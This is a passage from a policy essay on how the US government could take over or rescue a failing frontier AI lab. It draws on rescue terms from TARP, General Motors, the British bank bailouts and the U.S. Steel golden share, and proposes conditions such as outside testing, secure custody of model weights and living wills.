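4. **Audits.** Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
5. **A geopolitics division.** Specialists track other countries' progress and prepare for crises, including stolen weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
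6. **Verification.** Researchers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to future agreements, perhaps with controls built into chips.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much AI systems may do on their own, and the project plans how to use them for safety work.

These suggestions are informed but untested on a project of this kind. The board is probably the most important, because pauses and audits achieve little if the project's leaders can ignore them. Congress would also have to stop the president from firing board members at will.

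### Taking control through a rescue

The Cairo Review lists four events that could bring much tighter government control: a model with an obviously dangerous ability, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The list does not include a lab running out of money, which would put the government in a very different position.

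If the government acted for security reasons, it could choose which labs to control and spend months preparing. In a rescue, it would get whichever lab had failed, perhaps with a few weeks' warning. That lab might not have the most dangerous models. Its competitors would still be racing, so the government would pay for a lab without gaining the main safety benefit of a merger.

The lab would also be at its most vulnerable, because some of its security and safety staff would probably have left. Spies could offer money to employees whose shares had just become worthless. The government could send its own security staff quickly, but they would need time to learn the lab's systems. The independent board would take even longer, because Congress would have to create it.

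Treasury officials would probably be in charge, because the immediate problem would be unpaid bills. They would want to recover public money, so they might release models quickly to bring in revenue. Defense officials might see a chance to get a model without limits on its use. Anthropic refused them this, but a lab that depended on government money could hardly do the same. In an industry-wide slump, the government could rescue several labs one after another and end up with most of the country's frontier AI without ever deciding to create a national project.

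A slump would have one advantage for safety. Competitors would slow down too, so the government could stop training new models for a few months without falling far behind other domestic labs. It could use that time to secure the weights, persuade the remaining staff to stay and decide who would have the power to stop the next training run.

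## Conditions that could be attached to public money

A government has more power over a private lab just before it pays for a rescue than at almost any other time. If the owners' shares would be worth $30 billion after a rescue and nothing after a bankruptcy, the owners should accept any terms that cost them less than $30 billion. Once the government has paid, they have little reason to agree to anything more.

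### Why governments settle for weak terms

The owners have some bargaining power too. If a lab's collapse would cost the economy $200 billion and a rescue $60 billion, as in the earlier example, officials cannot convincingly threaten to let it fail.

Officials also have to work quickly. On October 13, 2008, the US Treasury called the heads of nine large banks to a meeting, and they agreed to a $125 billion deal by that evening. In March 2023, regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and agreed on Sunday to guarantee all its deposits, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. Scherer says some of the bank's wealthy customers spent the weekend pressing for that decision. Ramzanali expects Congress to rush in the same way after an AI crash and to shelve any reform that takes time to write.

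A government may weaken its terms further if it fears that firms will refuse them. In 2008 the Treasury wanted healthy banks to take part, so that accepting money would not mark a bank as weak, and it offered terms that healthy banks would like. It invested $10 billion in Goldman Sachs for a 5% annual dividend and warrants to buy $1.5 billion of shares. Three weeks earlier, Warren Buffett's company had invested $5 billion in Goldman for a 10% dividend and warrants to buy $5 billion of shares. A panel that Congress created to oversee the rescue extrapolated from the ten largest early deals and estimated that the Treasury paid $254 billion in 2008 for investments worth $176 billion.

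A government rescuing one lab would have less reason to be generous, because it would not need healthy labs to join in.

### What the bank rescue obtained

The warrants worked fairly well. Under the largest program of TARP, the 2008 bank bailout, each listed bank gave the Treasury ten-year warrants to buy shares worth 15% of the money it received, at a recent market price. The first 11 banks to buy back their warrants paid only about two-thirds of what the oversight panel thought the warrants were worth. The Treasury then bargained harder. Goldman paid $1.1 billion, and when JPMorgan Chase wouldn't meet the Treasury's price, the Treasury auctioned its JPMorgan warrants for about $950 million.

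The dividend limits were weaker. For three years, banks needed permission to raise their dividends, but they could keep paying them at the existing rate. A bank could therefore take public money meant to absorb losses and pass some of it to shareholders. When Citigroup and Bank of America needed second rescues, the government limited their dividends to one cent a share per quarter.

Congress also restricted executive pay. The 2008 law banned new "golden parachutes", or severance deals for departing executives, but left existing ones in place. Scherer reports that the head of General Motors left with $20 million in March 2009, after the company had taken more than $17 billion of public money. AIG paid over $165 million in retention bonuses within months of its rescue.

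Congress tightened the pay rules for bailed-out banks in February 2009 but also made it easier for them to repay the Treasury early. Ten large banks repaid $68 billion that June, partly to escape the rules. A lab could escape a safety condition in the same way if the condition ended with repayment.

None of these terms limited the risks that banks took with their loans, which rose after the rescue, as Duchin and Sosyura found.

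### Owners who promised not to interfere

When the Treasury became the main owner of General Motors in 2009, the Obama administration published principles for how the government would act as a reluctant shareholder. The government would set any conditions at the start and then leave daily business to the company. It would keep government employees off the board, vote only on major matters such as choosing directors, and sell its shares as soon as practicable.

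The Treasury mostly kept to these principles and sold its last shares after four and a half years. But the principles did not bind Congress. In June 2009, GM agreed to delay closing a parts warehouse in Massachusetts after a call from Barney Frank, the local congressman who chaired the House committee overseeing the bailout. That December, Congress gave a right to arbitration to car dealers that GM and Chrysler wanted to drop.

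In November 2008 the British Treasury set up a separate company, UK Financial Investments, to manage the public shares in two rescued banks, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds, on commercial lines and at arm's length from ministers. Ministers still pressed RBS to lend more in Britain and shrink its investment bank, and the bank's chief executive gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million in 2012 under political pressure. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that the arm's-length arrangement was largely a cover for direct government control.

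The British arrangement worked better for selling the government's shares than for keeping ministers out of the banks' decisions. The government finished selling its Lloyds shares in 2017 and recovered slightly more in total than it had paid. It finished selling its shares in RBS, by then called NatWest, in 2025, at a total loss of about £10 billion.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $14 billion. According to S&P Global (2025) and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, U.S. Steel needs consent to:

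- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad;
- cut the nearly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other plant before June 18, 2035, except for temporary shutdowns;
- make major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, with some exceptions;
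- make a major purchase of a competing American business.

The charter makes any of these actions void without consent, which is a much stronger remedy than a fine. While Donald Trump is president, he or someone he chooses holds the power to consent. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The law firm Cravath notes that the government had often demanded vetoes and board rights when it reviewed foreign purchases, but that a golden share was a significant departure.

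Within three months, the government threatened to use the veto for the first time. U.S. Steel had told 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November, though it planned to keep paying them (Fortune, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and it dropped the plan. The White House confirmed that the threat had been enough, according to Transport Topics.

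The golden share did what its designers wanted, but it has also drawn the president into U.S. Steel's business. By September 2026 the agreement was complicating union contract talks at the company and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, thought it put Trump in a difficult position. Workers can reasonably blame a president for a closure he had the power to stop.

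The share also gives the government one board seat. The companies had promised an independent director, but in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) Trump appointed David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer who had pressed Intel to hand over shares. The General Motors principles would have ruled him out. The companies did not release the full security agreement, as Fortune (2025) noted, so outsiders could not check all its terms.

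### Terms for a failing lab

Suppose a lab needs $60 billion to survive the next year, and Congress has agreed to provide it. The table lists eight terms the government could demand in return. Kalash has proposed the fullest set for AI companies. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) adds seven issues to settle before a state buys shares, including control, conflicts of interest and exit. Where no one has proposed a term for AI labs, the table adapts one from another industry.

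| Term | Danger it addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders lose first | Owners gamble because they expect a rescue | Adapted from AIG and British Energy; Kalash proposes warrants and Ramzanali suggests public shares |
| Protected money for safety | A lab short of cash cuts testing and security | Adapted from US rules for closing nuclear reactors |
| Outside testing before release | The lab rushes out a model to raise cash | Proposed for frontier labs generally, not as a rescue term |
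| Secure custody of weights | Theft, or sale to a careless buyer | Adapted from secured lending; Kalash proposes escrow for safety documents and essential model infrastructure |
| Information rights | Officials learn of trouble too late | Adapted from the failures at British Energy |
| No exemption from liability or antitrust law | The lab gets a hidden subsidy or a monopoly | Proposed by Kalash |
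| Limits on political direction | Officials misuse the lab | Proposed by Kalash; also in the General Motors principles |
| A dated exit | A temporary rescue becomes permanent | Adapted from TARP; Iqbal proposes agreeing on exit rules in advance |

The government could pay $5 billion a month instead of $60 billion at once, and stop if the lab broke the terms. But after spending $30 billion, officials would hesitate to let the lab fail over a late test report. Labs would be more likely to believe a threat of smaller penalties. Under TARP, a bank that missed six quarterly dividends had to let the Treasury choose two directors. Similarly, a lab that missed a security deadline could face a higher interest rate or have to give the government a board seat.

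**Losses for shareholders.** The government could take enough new shares to leave the old owners with 10% of the company. If the rescued lab were worth $100 billion, their stake would be worth $10 billion, which they would lose in a serious accident. The lab would have to issue the shares and change its charter before the first payment, because a founder with a special voting share could otherwise keep control. Executives would also have to give up their severance deals. This term could fail if cloud providers collected their full bills from public money. The Chrysler rescue avoided that problem by first requiring concessions from the company's banks and suppliers.

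**Protected money for safety.** American reactor owners must set aside money for dismantling their plants, usually in trusts that cannot be used for anything else. A lab's rescuers could set aside money for safety testing and security in the same way. If this work cost $2 billion a year, two years of funding would take $4 billion of the $60 billion. An independent trustee would pay the staff and the computing bills directly, and the contract would put the money beyond creditors' reach. The lab might label ordinary product work "safety", or cut its own spending on safety. The trustee would therefore need technical advisers and a record of what the lab spent on safety before the rescue.

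**Outside testing.** A rescue contract could ban a lab from releasing a model until outside testers had reported and the lab had fixed what they found. The government could enforce this by withholding the next payment. This would go further than two policy blueprints from 2026. OpenAI's, published in June, supported mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models, but the evaluators could only recommend changes, not approve or block a release, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. ARI (2026), published in August, would hold every covered developer's safety plan to minimum federal standards.

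Testing would fail if the government relaxed it to get its money back sooner. The tests need published standards. ARI complains that the administration already holds back models on unspecified criteria. The contract should also require some tests during training, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

**Custody of the weights.** Insurance Journal (2026) reports growing concern in Washington about theft of model weights by foreign adversaries and insiders. The contract could limit the number of copies, require two people to approve any transfer and pay security staff a bonus for staying. Government inspectors should check these measures before the first payment, because no penalty can undo a theft. The government could also take the weights as collateral for its loan, but the law firm Baker Donelson warns that a bankrupt company may be unable to transfer them without consent or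 regulatory clearance. Giving the government its own copy would make a takeover easier but would also give thieves another target.

**Information rights.** Officials would get weekly cash forecasts, test results, prompt reports of security breaches and direct access to engineers. Lying to them about these matters would be a federal crime. This term is inexpensive, and the lab would have little reason to refuse it. It would fail if nobody in government could understand the reports or if too few people read them. Only one full-time official enforced the rules on British Energy. Officials might also leak a lab's secrets to its competitors, so the contract should say who may see what.

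**No legal exemptions.** A government that is short of money may offer legal protection instead. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that labs volunteering their models for federal review could receive liability protections, including freedom from some state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kalash would rule out any such waiver for a company in which the government owns shares. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) goes further and proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for catastrophic harm even without proof that the developer was careless. Victims and state attorneys general could enforce these laws in court without the president's help.

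Liability gives a failing lab less reason to be careful, because the lab could not pay the damages from a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says a sudden $20 billion claim would probably bankrupt most AI startups, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since become far too valuable for a claim of that size to bankrupt them.

In 2008, regulators helped the biggest banks buy failing ones, and the four largest still dominate American banking. Scherer wants antitrust regulators to stop technology giants from buying OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply after a crash. But a rich company with good security might be the safest owner for the labs' model weights, and it would need no public money. Applying ordinary antitrust law, which already allows some mergers with failing firms, seems better than banning these purchases or waiving the law for them.

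**Limits on political direction.** Kalash would give the government no special power to direct what a model says or to suppress lawful speech. A golden share in a lab could still carry vetoes, but only over selling or copying the weights, foreign control and closing the safety team. An independent commission, not the president, should hold the share and publish each use of it. The lab could ask a court to strike down an order on any other matter. Informal pressure would be much harder to stop. At Granite City a message from the commerce secretary was enough, and a lab waiting for its next $5 billion would probably not sue.

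**Exit schedule.** TARP's dividend rose from 5% to 9% after five years, which gave banks a reason to repay without forcing the Treasury to sell when prices were low. A lab's contract could include a similar increase and require the government to sell a fifth of its shares each year from the third year on, unless Congress voted for a delay. Congress might vote for a delay every year, but under a rigid schedule, buyers would offer less because they would know the government had to sell. A 20% discount on a $60 billion stake would cost the government $12 billion.

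The government should keep its safety terms in force after it sells its stake. If testing and custody rules ended with repayment, a reckless lab would have the strongest reason to repay early. The contract could make the rules last ten years, but the lab may still be able to escape them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that contracts are least binding when they are most needed, because a lab facing an order to stop can withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad. The rescue law itself should therefore contain the rules, and preferably apply them to every frontier lab.

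Negotiators would face many other requests. For example, AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls for living wages and health insurance for data center workers. Such terms may be worthwhile, but a team with one weekend should settle custody and information rights first, because officials can add a wage rule to a later payment but cannot undo the theft of model weights.

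### Planning for failure in advance

Since the 2008 crisis, large American banks have had to write "living wills", which *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) describes as plans for how a bank could fail safely under ordinary bankruptcy law. Regulators can reject a plan and then limit the bank's business. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. Wells Fargo did not fix its plan in time, so regulators temporarily barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying nonbank businesses.

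A lab's plan would name the people who guard the weights and describe how to retain those staff. It would list the customers that could not switch providers quickly, the contracts needed to serve them and the companies that could take over the data centers. It could also include a draft of the eight terms above, so that officials would not have to write them in a hurry. The lab could also set aside money. If guarding the weights and keeping key staff cost $50 million a month, a six-month reserve would be $300 million, less than two days of Anthropic's computing payments for the coming year.

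Planning would also improve the government's bargaining position. If a plan reduced the cost of a collapse from $200 billion to $50 billion, letting the lab fail would be cheaper than a $60 billion rescue, and officials could refuse weak terms. One lab's plan probably could not reduce the cost that much by itself, because much of the damage would fall on data center companies and their lenders, so the largest of those would need plans too.

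Nobody appears to have proposed requiring a full living will from AI labs. The closest proposal is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, which would automatically turn failed AI and computing providers into public utilities if the economy depended on them. Levies on the industry would fund this. The government would value the companies by their assets instead of paying "bubble prices" for their shares, and it would keep their technology from foreign adversaries and domestic monopolists. Deciding this in advance would mean officials didn't have to negotiate a rescue over a weekend. But levies would raise little in an industry-wide slump, and a fixed outcome would rule out a private sale even when that was safer.

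*AI Debris* (2026) proposes formal plans for withdrawing failed AI systems, with a named officer responsible for the remaining risks. The plans would help a hospital that had to stop using a model, but they do not cover the bankruptcy of the model's developer.

Officials may also ignore a plan when the crisis comes. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan about three months before it failed, and regulators still guaranteed every deposit. Switzerland had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 it arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. In 2010 Congress created a special power to liquidate large financial companies, but the US government has never used it. Officials would be more likely to follow a lab's plan in a crisis if they had rehearsed it and the reserve were already funded.
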